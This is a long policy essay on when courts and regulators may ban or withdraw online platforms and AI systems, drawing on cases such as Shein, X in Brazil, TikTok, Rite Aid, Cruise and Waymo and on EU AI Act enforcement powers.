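In late 2025 the French state asked a Paris court to block Shein's website for three months. Outside sellers had offered prohibited weapons, medicines that may not be sold online, and sex dolls that looked like little girls on the site's marketplace. The state relied on a law that lets a judge order measures to prevent or stop harm caused by online content.

On 19 December the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2025) agreed that the sales had caused serious harm, but refused the block because it would be disproportionate. The judges called the illegal offers particularly serious but occasional, and found no evidence of a systemic failure of control. The site sold hundreds of thousands of items, mainly clothes (Blocman, 2026, *Court ruling on the sale of childlike sex dolls on Shein*). Shein had removed every illegal product within 24 hours and voluntarily closed its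 whole marketplace. According to RetailDetail, the public prosecutor's office had not supported the state's request.

The court dealt separately with sex products that adults may lawfully buy. Shein had shown these, some with pornographic pictures, to anyone who clicked a button confirming that they were over 18. The judges barred Shein from resuming those sales without a real age check, with a penalty of €10,000 per breach for up to twelve months. They limited the order to the one fault that would probably have recurred without it.

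The state appealed, this time asking the court to suspend only the marketplace, not the whole site, as CP24's *French appeals court rejects Shein suspension* (2026) reported. It lost again on 19 March 2026. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Decision de la cour d appel de Paris* (2026), the original harm had ended and the state had proved neither present harm nor certain future harm. The judges noted Shein's new checks on products and sellers and held that nobody had shown them to be ineffective. They kept the order on age checks.

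This puts a heavy burden on the authority, since few regulators could prove that future harm is certain. The approach is reasonable for a shop that has taken the dolls off sale, because anyone can see whether they return. It would be riskier for a chatbot, where a fix may work for the reported prompts but fail for slightly different ones. Testing contradicted xAI's assurances to the Dutch court about Grok. A judge in an AI case should therefore ask the company for test results before accepting that the harm has ended.

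On the same day, the same court, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, refused the state's request to block all of Kick because illegal content made up less than 1% of the platform. For months, a Kick channel had shown people hurting and humiliating a man named Raphaël Graven, and had encouraged viewers to pay for more. He died during a live broadcast in August 2025. The court ordered Kick to keep the channel inaccessible from France and to remove any rebroadcast of the abuse that came to its attention.

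The 1% figure is a weak argument by itself, for the same reason as the ratio in the Fennel example. It also depends on what is measured, since the illegal share was presumably close to zero across Kick as a whole and very high on that channel. Harmful answers would also make up less than 1% of the output of nearly every general-purpose chatbot, so a rule based on that share would protect those chatbots from a ban, whatever the harm. A better reason for the decision is that the court could isolate the channel and close it.

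### Telegram in Spain

A Spanish judge reached a similar conclusion only after ordering a block. On 22 March 2024 Santiago Pedraz, of the national court in Madrid, told internet providers to suspend the messaging app Telegram throughout Spain. Several media companies had complained that users were sharing their programmes without permission. Pedraz had asked the authorities in the British Virgin Islands, where Telegram had a registered company, to help identify the people behind certain accounts, but they had not answered.

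Three days later, after asking the police how suspending Telegram would affect users, Pedraz withdrew the order as disproportionate. Millions of people in Spain used Telegram, most of them for ordinary messages. He weighed the collateral blocking carefully, but he should have done so before signing the order.

### X in Brazil

Brazil's block on X lasted much longer. In 2024 Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered X to block accounts he was investigating over disinformation and attacks on Brazil's democratic institutions. X refused, calling the orders illegal censorship, and accumulated fines. On 17 August it announced that it was closing its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. Brazilian law requires foreign companies operating in the country to have a legal representative there. Moraes gave X 24 hours to appoint a new one, and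 when it did not, he suspended the platform nationwide on 30 August.

Moraes required X to obey the orders about the accounts, pay its fines and name a representative before it could return. A panel of five justices, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the suspension on 2 September. X met all three conditions, and Moraes restored access on 8 October, ending a suspension of less than six weeks.

The case for the block is that Moraes had already tried narrower measures. He had ordered X to block particular accounts and fined it when it refused. X had no representative in Brazil, so he had nobody to serve with the next order. X could also end the ban whenever it chose.

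The ban is also open to strong objections. More than 20 million Brazilians lost a social network because of a dispute over a small number of accounts. Many of the original orders were secret, so outsiders could not judge whether X had good grounds for refusing them. Moraes issued those orders himself and then decided how to punish X for disobeying them. He also threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for anyone who reached X through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. This penalised ordinary users for the company's disobedience and was not needed to put pressure on X.

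Defying court orders justifies a ban only if the orders were lawful. Otherwise a government could issue an order it has no right to make, wait for the company to refuse, and use the refusal to close the platform. Someone other than the judge who issued the orders should therefore review them before a ban takes effect.

### The American law on TikTok

The United States threatened TikTok with a ban because Chinese law requires its owner, ByteDance, to assist Chinese intelligence work. In April 2024 Congress passed an act making it unlawful to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued that this violated their freedom of speech. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the challenge in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025.

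The result depended largely on how strictly the justices examined the law. American courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law that restricts speech for reasons unrelated to content faces only intermediate scrutiny. It must serve an important government interest without burdening "substantially more speech than necessary", but it does not have to be the mildest measure that would work.

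The Court assumed without deciding that the law restricted speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny. Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users, including their contacts and locations, and that concern didn't depend on what users posted. The government also argued that China might secretly manipulate which videos Americans saw. Preventing that comes much closer to regulating content, so the Court avoided ruling on that argument, finding that Congress would have passed the law to prevent the data collection alone.

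TikTok proposed several milder measures, including warnings to users, limits on sharing data, and a security agreement it had negotiated with the government in 2021 and 2022. The US Supreme Court upheld the ban despite these alternatives, reasoning that the government has latitude to choose among reasonable solutions. It stressed that the ban would end if ByteDance sold TikTok. A European court applying proportionality would have had to examine the alternatives more closely.

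TikTok might have lost under a stricter test too. The appeals court had assumed strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law. Justice Gorsuch doubted that the law was neutral about content, but he considered it justified because officials had spent years exploring alternatives with TikTok and found them inadequate. Those negotiations resemble the check for narrower measures that the European Court of Human Rights found missing in cases against Turkey and Russia.

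The evidence of harm was the weakest part of the case. The justices did not find that China had used TikTok to obtain Americans' data, but deferred to Congress's prediction that it might. They relied only on the public record, not on the government's secret evidence. They called their ruling narrow and said that a law aimed at any other company would need a separate assessment.

The American government could use the same argument about data to defend a ban on a Chinese chatbot such as DeepSeek, but it might need a different act. The current act names TikTok and ByteDance and also covers other apps that let users create, share and view content, which may not include a chatbot that answers each user privately. The argument about data would not support banning ChatGPT for its answers. If those answers count as speech, the government would also have to satisfy strict scrutiny and overcome American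 courts' suspicion of prior restraints.

### What became of TikTok

TikTok went offline in the United States that weekend but was back "before many users even missed it", according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). President Trump, who took office on 20 January, repeatedly postponed enforcement. The act allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, but ByteDance kept TikTok for a year. The last pause, of 120 days, came in an executive order of September 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*.

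ByteDance transferred the American business to a joint venture on 22 January 2026, a day before that pause ran out. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investor from Abu Dhabi, own a combined 45% of it, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance keeps 19.9%, as SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026) reported, just below the 20% at which the act treats a company as under foreign control. In July, Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) reported that government lawyers now thought the administration could use the app. The site, a long-standing critic of the ban, thinks the government dropped its claims of danger once Trump's allies had a stake.

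The threat of a ban changed who owns TikTok, and American users kept the app. But if the danger was as pressing as Congress believed, the government left 170 million people exposed to it for a year after the deadline. That delay suggests that a short extension for further negotiation in January 2025 would have done little harm. It doesn't show that the justices were wrong about the law, since they were reviewing Congress's judgement and could not know what the next president would do.

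### Which reasons succeeded

| Main reason for the block | Platform | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful content on part of the service | Google Sites, YouTube, Shein, Kick, Telegram | Courts refused, reversed or condemned the block |
| Coverage of protests and a political pamphlet | Three Russian news sites | Strasbourg found no legitimate aim |
| Violent posts during riots | TikTok in New Caledonia | A short block could have been lawful, but not an indefinite one |
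| Defiance of court orders, with no legal representative | X in Brazil | Supreme Court panel upheld the block |
| Control by a foreign adversary | TikTok in the United States | Supreme Court upheld the law |

Courts were more willing to block a platform for defiance or foreign control than for bad content. This is better explained by the lack of milder measures than by the seriousness of the harm, since Kick stayed online after a man died on it, while the TikTok ban was upheld without proof that China had taken any American's data. A court can have dolls removed from a shop or one channel closed, but it cannot get a company that ignores its orders to block accounts. Similarly, removing videos from TikTok would not have changed who could obtain its users' data. The decisions on two television channels follow the same pattern, with defiance important in the NIT case and state control in the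 RT case.

The comparison is only rough, because these courts applied different tests and the Strasbourg court has not ruled on X or on the American law. Defiance does not always justify a block either. The Turkish government said YouTube had refused to remove some of the videos, but the block was still unlawful because no statute allowed it. Pedraz got no answer to his request about Telegram and still concluded that a suspension went too far. Neither company had openly rejected a court's authority as X did.

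A regulator with evidence that a chatbot gives harmful answers would therefore do well to begin with a precise, lawful order to stop them. The regulator probably won't need a ban if the company complies, and will have a much stronger case for one if it refuses. Malaysia roughly followed this course with Grok, although it did not ask a court first.

A company may try to comply and fail because the harmful ability is part of the model. Its case resembles Shein's in that it has defied nobody and its fault is bad content. But Shein could take the dolls off sale, and if neither a filter nor retraining works, this company has nothing comparable to remove. Its position is then closer to TikTok's, where the risk came with the service itself, and a judge could uphold a ban without departing from the decisions that protected Shein and Kick.

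## Repeat offenders: copyright strikes, Rite Aid and Cruise

Brazil suspended X after the company refused several court orders, and Moldova closed NIT after eleven smaller penalties, but neither country had set in advance how many offences count as a pattern. A chatbot's offences are even harder to count, because a single fault can make it give the same harmful answer hundreds of times a day. Laws on persistent offenders online offer some criteria, although legislators designed them for human offenders. In 2023 American regulators also took AI systems out of use at two companies with very different records. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used a system that made thousands of errors over several years, while the robotaxi company Cruise lost its permits three weeks after one collision.

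### Four criteria in the Digital Services Act

Under Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, online platforms must suspend users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content". The platform has to warn the user first, and the suspension may last only for a reasonable period, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Content is manifestly illegal if an ordinary person can see that it is illegal without any legal analysis. The article sets no number of offences. Instead, the platform must judge each case by four criteria:

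1. The number of illegal items the user posted in a given period.
2. Their share of everything the user posted in that period.
3. The gravity of the misuse, including the kind of content and its consequences.
4. The user's intention, where the platform can identify it.

Article 23 covers people and organisations that post on a platform, not chatbots, and Article 51 covers restricting access to a whole platform. But the four criteria are easy to try out on a chatbot. Suppose a user posts death threats on a social network, and a chatbot writes death threats to named people when its users ask it to.

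| In one month | User | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 40 | 6,000,000 |
| Death threats | 10 | 300 |
| Share of all messages | 25% | 0.005% |

The chatbot wrote 30 times as many threats, but the user's share is 5,000 times as high. Most platforms would readily suspend the user. The chatbot's share is as poor a guide as it was for Kick, since two million more requests for recipes would cut it by a quarter without preventing any threats. It is more useful to compare the 300 threats with the number of times users asked for one. If they asked 1,000 times, the chatbot complied 30% of the time, which is a very high rate.

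The absolute number still matters because it is the best guide to how many people could be harmed. If twice as many people used the chatbot, it might write 600 threats in response to 2,000 requests. The system would be no worse than before, but there would be twice as many potential victims.

A death threat is serious whoever writes it, but a regulator would also want to know how many users sent the threats. Intention is the hardest criterion to apply because the users wanted threats and the company presumably did not. The regulator would have to ask what the company knew and how it responded.

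What the company knows also affects how offences should be counted. If each of the 300 threats were a separate offence, the chatbot would become a repeat offender within hours, before anyone had told the company. A rival could also inflate the number by asking for threats all day. A fairer rule would treat the 300 threats as one fault, and start counting once the regulator has described the fault to the company and allowed time to fix it. If the chatbot still complies with 28% of such requests after the deadline, that is a second offence, and missing another deadline would be a third. A pattern would then mean repeated failures to fix a fault, however many harmful answers it produces.

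### Cox's thirteen steps

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects internet providers from most claims over their customers' illegal downloads, but only if they adopt and reasonably carry out a policy of cutting off "repeat infringers" in appropriate circumstances. A provider that ignores this condition breaks no law but risks lawsuits. Congress did not define "repeat infringer", so it left providers to decide how many infringements make someone one.

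Cox Communications, an internet provider with millions of customers, had a thirteen-strike policy. In *BMG v. Cox* (2018), a federal appeals court described how Cox responded as copyright owners sent more notices about the same customer.

| Notice | Cox's response |
|---|---|
| 1st | None |
| 2nd to 7th | A warning by email |
| 8th and 9th | Access only to a warning page, until the customer clicks to acknowledge it |
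| 10th and 11th | Suspension until the customer phones a technician |
| 12th | Suspension until the customer speaks to a specialised technician |
| 13th | Suspension, and Cox considers ending the contract for the first time |

In practice, Cox was even more lenient. It counted no more than one notice per customer per day, ignored any notices a copyright owner sent beyond a daily limit, and reset each customer's count every six months. For a time, its staff reconnected customers soon after cutting them off. The court held that Cox had not carried out its policy in any meaningful way and had therefore lost its protection.

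Cox had argued that only customers a court had found liable were repeat infringers. The judges disagreed. Under that definition, Cox would have had almost nobody to cut off, because copyright owners seldom sue individual customers. But an infringement notice is only an accusation, and it identifies an internet connection rather than a person, so a family could lose its access because of a visitor's downloads.

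In a second case, Sony and other music companies relied on more than 163,000 notices. They argued that Cox had kept repeat infringers for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who did not pay, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). A jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the amount but held Cox liable for contributing to its customers' infringement.

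The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on 25 March 2026. A provider is liable for contributing to infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. The copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it, and knowing that customers will infringe is not enough. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed only with the result, as Schmitz (2026) noted in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al*. Sotomayor would have kept an older test, under which a company can also be liable for materially contributing to infringement, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

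The ruling removes much of providers' reason to cut off repeat infringers, because a provider that is not liable hardly needs protection from liability. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, Perkins Coie still expects most providers to keep following the 1998 rules as an extra safeguard.

An AI company might cite the ruling to argue that it merely supplies a general tool, even if it knows some customers misuse it. That argument has some force when a customer takes a harmless answer and does something illegal with it. It is much weaker when the answer itself is illegal, such as a threat, because the chatbot wrote it, while Cox only carried files its customers had chosen. The ruling also concerns liability for copyright infringement and does not limit what a safety regulator may order.

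### The French ruling on internet access

A law France passed in 2009 would have allowed a new public authority, HADOPI, to suspend people's internet access for two months to a year over illegal downloads. They could not have signed up with another provider during the suspension, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2009-580 DC of 10 June 2009* (2009).

The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether French laws are constitutional, struck down this power before HADOPI could use it. It held that freedom of expression includes access to the internet, because the internet had become so important to democratic life, and that only a judge could take that access away. It also objected that subscribers would have had to prove someone else was responsible for the downloads, which reversed the presumption of innocence. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the ruling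 left HADOPI able only to send warnings. Parliament then gave the power to judges, but courts hardly used it, and the government abolished the penalty in 2013.

The ruling does not mean that only a judge may close a chatbot. Someone who loses one chatbot can usually switch to another, but a French subscriber would have lost all internet access. The ruling would be much more relevant if a government barred a person from every AI service after a few accusations of misuse.

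### The enforcement pyramid

The theory behind rising penalties comes largely from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They drew a regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the licence and, at the tip, revocation. The regulator normally starts at the base, moves up when a company resists and moves down when it cooperates. Most cases should end near the base.

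Small penalties can be effective, but only if companies believe the regulator will eventually use a large one. Suppose repairing a fault costs a company €3 million, and the fine for leaving it alone is €100,000. A company that cares only about money will pay the fine. But if it thinks that leaving the fault alone also carries a one in five chance of a suspension costing €50 million, the expected cost of doing nothing rises to €10.1 million, so the repair is cheaper. If it puts the chance at one in a hundred, the expected cost of doing nothing is only €600,000, and it will still pay the fine. Cox's customers had little reason to expect that a large penalty would follow the small ones.

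The main criticism is that the pyramid ties the response too closely to how the company reacts. In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued that a regulator may have to start near the top when a breach could be catastrophic. They added that competition or its own culture may influence a company more than the regulator does. That might be true of an AI company racing to release its next model.

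Ayres and Braithwaite partly answered this by treating the base as the presumed starting point rather than a fixed rule. Braithwaite later matched the levels to kinds of company, with persuasion for those willing to comply, deterrence for those that calculate whether to comply, and incapacitation for the incompetent or irrational. Incapacitation means taking away a company's ability to do harm, as a ban does. An AI company that wants to repair its model but cannot would belong in the last group, because larger fines would not give it the skill it lacks.

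### Rite Aid's watchlist

From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The system compared each customer's face with a watchlist of tens of thousands of pictures and alerted staff on their phones when it found a match. For most pictures on the list, Rite Aid told staff to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

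In a December 2023 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that thousands of these alerts had identified the wrong person. In one five-day period, a single picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops around the country. Staff in the Bronx added another picture in May 2020, and by July it had set off more than 1,000 alerts, nearly all in or near Los Angeles. Because of false matches, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, and called the police about a Black woman whom the system had matched with a picture of "a white lady with blonde hair".

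According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it, even though the supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for mistaken identifications. Rite Aid should have known about the false matches by the time it changed suppliers, but it again asked for no test results. The new system let employees record whether an alert was right. Rite Aid's policy required them to do this for every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they failed to do it for about two-thirds of them.

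Rite Aid could have raised the score at which the system sent an alert. This would have prevented some false matches, especially in mostly Black or Asian areas and for women's names, where alerts tended to have low scores. The FTC did not discuss this option separately, but its complaint shows why a higher threshold would not have been enough. Many pictures on the watchlist were blurred or badly lit, and one bad picture could match many strangers. Staff usually could not see an alert's score, and nobody had trained them to compare faces. Rite Aid also kept no proper record of errors, so it could not work out which threshold would be safe.

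The company had also broken a 2010 FTC order that required it to protect personal information and to check that its suppliers did the same. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had since carried out many of these checks only orally and had failed to keep the required records. The order covered data security, not false matches in facial recognition, so Rite Aid was a repeat offender only in handling personal information. The earlier breach was good evidence that the company might neglect new duties, but it was not evidence about the accuracy of the cameras.

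The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them, the FTC announced. This went further than Italy's action against OpenAI, which did not require the company to delete a model. According to an FTC guide to the case, Rite Aid would need solid proof that any other automated biometric security system was accurate before using it, and would have to shut the system down if errors threatened to harm customers.

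Rite Aid disputed the allegations, and no court tested them because the company settled. Rite Aid had stopped using the technology three years before the ban, so the ban blocked almost no legitimate uses. That makes it much easier to defend than a ban on a popular chatbot. The FTC left the suppliers free to sell their software to other shops, which makes sense if the main problem was how Rite Aid used it. But the complaint contains no evidence that either product would have worked well if used more carefully.

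### One collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to the *Order of Suspension* (2023) from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars.

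On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. It gave two main reasons. The attempt to pull over suggested that Cruise's cars might not respond safely when they hit a person, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV wrote that at a meeting on 3 October Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention that the car moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

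Cruise gave a different account of the video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the company's board. According to the programmer Dan Luu's detailed notes on its report, the firm concluded that Cruise had probably tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it in three meetings with officials. But more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging that morning, and nobody mentioned it to the DMV. Managers had planned to let the video "speak for itself". An official of the California Public Utilities Commission (2023) stated under oath that a Cruise employee had described the car as stopping immediately and had left out the rest.

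Cruise was hardly a repeat offender by number of incidents. Quinn Emanuel's report described the collision as the company's first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles, though the DMV had already got Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet that August after other crashes. But all of Cruise's cars ran much the same software, so a wrong manoeuvre by one was likely to recur in any other that faced the same situation, whereas one human driver's panic after a crash is little reason to suspect other drivers. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles over the fault. One incident can therefore reveal a pattern in software if engineers can show that the same conditions would produce the same behaviour.

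The safety problem alone would probably not have justified a long suspension. Cruise could have programmed its cars to stay where they were after hitting someone, and the DMV could have tested the change before letting them back on the road. Repairing the DMV's trust in the company was harder. A regulator that cannot rely on a company's reports cannot safely agree to a milder measure, because it needs honest reports to know whether the measure works.

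The order was proportionate in some respects. Cruise could keep testing with a safety driver and could apply to get its permits back once it had fixed the problems, although the suspension had no set end date.

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the same grounds for suspending the commercial permit and adds that driverless testing posed an unreasonable risk to the public. Cruise could ask for a hearing within five days, but the suspension stayed in force until then. The DMV had already had the full video for eleven days, so it could probably have heard Cruise's case before imposing the suspension.

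Cruise never got its driverless permits back. In November 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash, and a month later its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, has had more repeated faults but has kept its cars on the road. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, began investigating why Waymo's robotaxis were driving past stopped school buses. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases that school year, including one in which a pupil was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that new software would solve the problem.

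Waymo responded in December by recalling 3,067 vehicles. Under American car safety law, a recall can be a software update that doesn't require taking any car off the road. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reported that all the affected cars had already received the update by 17 November. Waymo refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts because it believed the update was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

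The recall apparently did not fix the problem. Federal accident investigators at the NTSB are examining further incidents in Austin from January 2026. On 6 November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked and said most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

Waymo paused freeway trips in May 2026 after several of its cars drove into closed construction zones. In June it recalled almost 4,000 vehicles, its fourth recall in 28 months according to WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026). It resumed freeway trips in late July. Then three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and on 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from all freeways in the state, citing "recurring incursions" and an imminent hazard. According to *DMV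 Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), Waymo may still use other streets, where it provides most of its more than half a million weekly trips, and can return to freeways once it proves that its cars handle construction zones safely.

Cruise lost its whole driverless service while Waymo lost only the freeways, and the number of incidents cannot explain the difference. Cruise's car seriously injured a woman, while Waymo reported no collisions in either series of faults. Waymo's freeway driving was also easy to separate from the rest of its service, and no regulator has accused Waymo of hiding what its cars did. The authorities' powers differ too, because NHTSA can require a recall but, unlike the DMV, does not license robotaxis.

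The freeway ban roughly follows the pyramid. The DMV first accepted repairs, then removed the one function that had failed when the fault returned. The response to the school bus fault is harder to defend. A child could die the first time a car misjudges a stopped bus, and Waymo's assurances had proved wrong by December 2025. Keeping its cars away from school bus routes while pupils were getting on and off would have inconvenienced passengers little. Taking every Waymo off the road would have been excessive, particularly if its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, as the company's own data suggest.

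### Version, model family or company

The school bus recall covered software released from 20 August 2025 until just before 5 November 2025, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. None of Waymo's cars were still running that software when the company filed the recall. If each software version were treated as a separate offender, Waymo would have started again with a clean record in November, even though its cars kept passing school buses. AI companies replace their chatbots' models every few months, so counting by version would help them in the same way that Cox helped its customers by resetting their counts every six months.

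A model family (models that share the same underlying training) is a better unit for faults that come from that training. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one model, so a dangerous ability found in one is probably present in the other. A flaw in Fable 5's filter is not evidence against Mythos 5 in the same way. Families also have vague boundaries, so a company could call its next model the start of a new family.

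Counting by company avoids this problem, and it suits cases like Rite Aid's, where the company remained careless after changing suppliers. But a large AI company runs dozens of services and will always have some breach on its record. If a late privacy notice counted towards a ban on a chatbot that writes death threats, every large company would soon look like a persistent offender.

It would be better to count repeat offences by fault, across all versions of a system. Suppose version 3 of a chatbot complies with 30% of requests to write death threats, and the regulator sends the company a warning with the prompts it used. Version 4 complies with 2%, but version 5 complies with 28%. This would count as a repeat offence, even though it is version 5's first. It is also a worse failure than the original one, because the company already had the prompts and could have run them before the release.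 Breaches of other kinds would count only as evidence of whether the company keeps its promises and reports honestly.

For this to work, the regulator has to define the fault in its first warning. "Writes death threats to named people" is specific enough to test, but "helps users harm others" is so broad that almost any later failure would count as a repeat offence. The regulator should also keep some test prompts secret, so that the company can't pass by blocking only the ones it has seen. An old fault should stop counting after a set period, perhaps two years or several clean releases, whichever comes later.

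Violations should also go on the record of whoever can fix the fault. If a developer publishes a model that refuses to write threats and another company retrains it to comply, the second company should be responsible for the threats. If a developer sells a faulty model to ten companies, a regulator that bans those companies one by one will treat each as a first offender and leave the model's fault unfixed.

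## What EU and UK statutes require before a system is banned

A repeat offence is easiest to establish when the company has had a clear warning and time to fix the fault. Most of the statutes that let European authorities remove a whole AI system take a similar approach. None of them requires a set number of harmful answers or earlier penalties. Under the EU's AI Act, its Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, an authority mainly has to determine whether the company broke a duty and whether it fixed the problem when told to. The EU's new ban on "nudification" tools is different, because such a tool can be illegal from the day it goes on sale.

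### The national procedure in the AI Act

The AI Act works much like the EU's safety rules for toys and machinery. Each country has market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale there. The text in the European Commission's *Article 79* sets out what they do about an AI system that may be dangerous:

1. The authority needs sufficient reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It then evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
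2. If the system does not comply, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The deadline may be no longer than 15 working days.
3. If the company does not do enough in time, the authority provisionally restricts or prohibits the system on its national market, or has it withdrawn or recalled.
4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, and passes on the company's arguments. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries have to restrict the system too. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the period is 30 days.

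Article 79 takes its definition of risk from a 2019 regulation on market surveillance. A product presents a risk if it could do more harm than is reasonable and acceptable in its intended or foreseeable use. This definition allows some harm, so one bad answer from a chatbot would not be enough to meet it.

A risk is not enough by itself either, because the authority must also find a breach of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 82* makes an exception for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An authority can order corrections to a high-risk system that follows every rule but is still dangerous. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments agreed in June 2026, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, national authorities have little to enforce beyond the Act's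 prohibitions and transparency rules.

Fennel, the hypothetical chatbot, puts health at risk by giving wrong medicine doses, but as a general chatbot it may not be breaching any AI Act duty that applies today. The health regulator would probably have to use medical device law instead.

The limit of 15 working days would have been just long enough for Fable 5's new classifier. A company that had to retrain its model would usually miss the deadline and have to take the system off the market until retraining was finished.

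The company also has a right to be heard. The 2019 regulation requires an authority to state its exact grounds and allow at least 10 working days for a reply before it acts. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure. Ofcom gave TV Novosti only a week to reply before it revoked RT's licences.

Under the June amendments, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, generally supervises a chatbot instead of national authorities when the same company makes both the chatbot and its model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The AI Office has the same powers as a national authority, including withdrawal and recall, though with some extra safeguards.

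### Withdrawal and recall

Withdrawal stops further supply of a system, while recall takes it back from people who already have it, or disables it. For a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, the two are nearly the same, because the company can end everyone's access at once. The difference matters more for software that customers install. If a hospital scanner contains a faulty AI system, withdrawal stops further sales but leaves the scanners already sold in use. South Korea's pause on DeepSeek downloads was close to a withdrawal, since people who had the app could keep using it.

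The EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but it defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems. A single model may run inside hundreds of other companies' products, and it is unclear whether a recall would require the developer to disable all of them.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks and serve as the basis for many products. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties of companies that develop such models since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that are designed to escalate:

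1. Information. The Commission can require a developer to hand over documents about its model.
2. Evaluation. If the documents are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or have independent experts do so. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it must first consult the board of member states' representatives, and it can request access to the model, including its source code.
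3. Measures. The Commission can ask the developer to meet its legal duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Systemic risks come from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through products built on them. The Commission's examples include chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

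Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce such a risk only after its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not define this phrase, which presumably rules out acting on a newspaper report alone but does not require that anyone has been harmed. Test results showing that a model helps beginners make a nerve agent would probably be enough.

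The clause on withdrawing a model does not include this condition. If the clause is read literally, the Commission needs stronger evidence to ask for a better filter than to ask for the whole model to be withdrawn. The only written test for withdrawal is that the request must be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably take those words to require proportionality, so the Commission would have to explain why a better filter was not enough. Setting the higher threshold for withdrawal would still have been safer.

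The Commission may also hold a structured dialogue with the developer before it asks for anything. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. The article makes this step optional, but the Commission has called informal compliance talks its first choice and says it may use its formal powers if talks are not enough.

This procedure would have suited the dispute over Fable 5 quite well, since Anthropic could have offered its new classifier as a binding commitment. But it would have been slower than the US Commerce Department's order.

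Developers have the same rights to a hearing as other companies under the 2019 regulation, with the necessary adaptations, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Article 93 does not let the Commission order internet providers to block the model. A fine is a much stronger threat to a company with European customers than to one that denies the EU's authority, as DeepSeek did in Italy.

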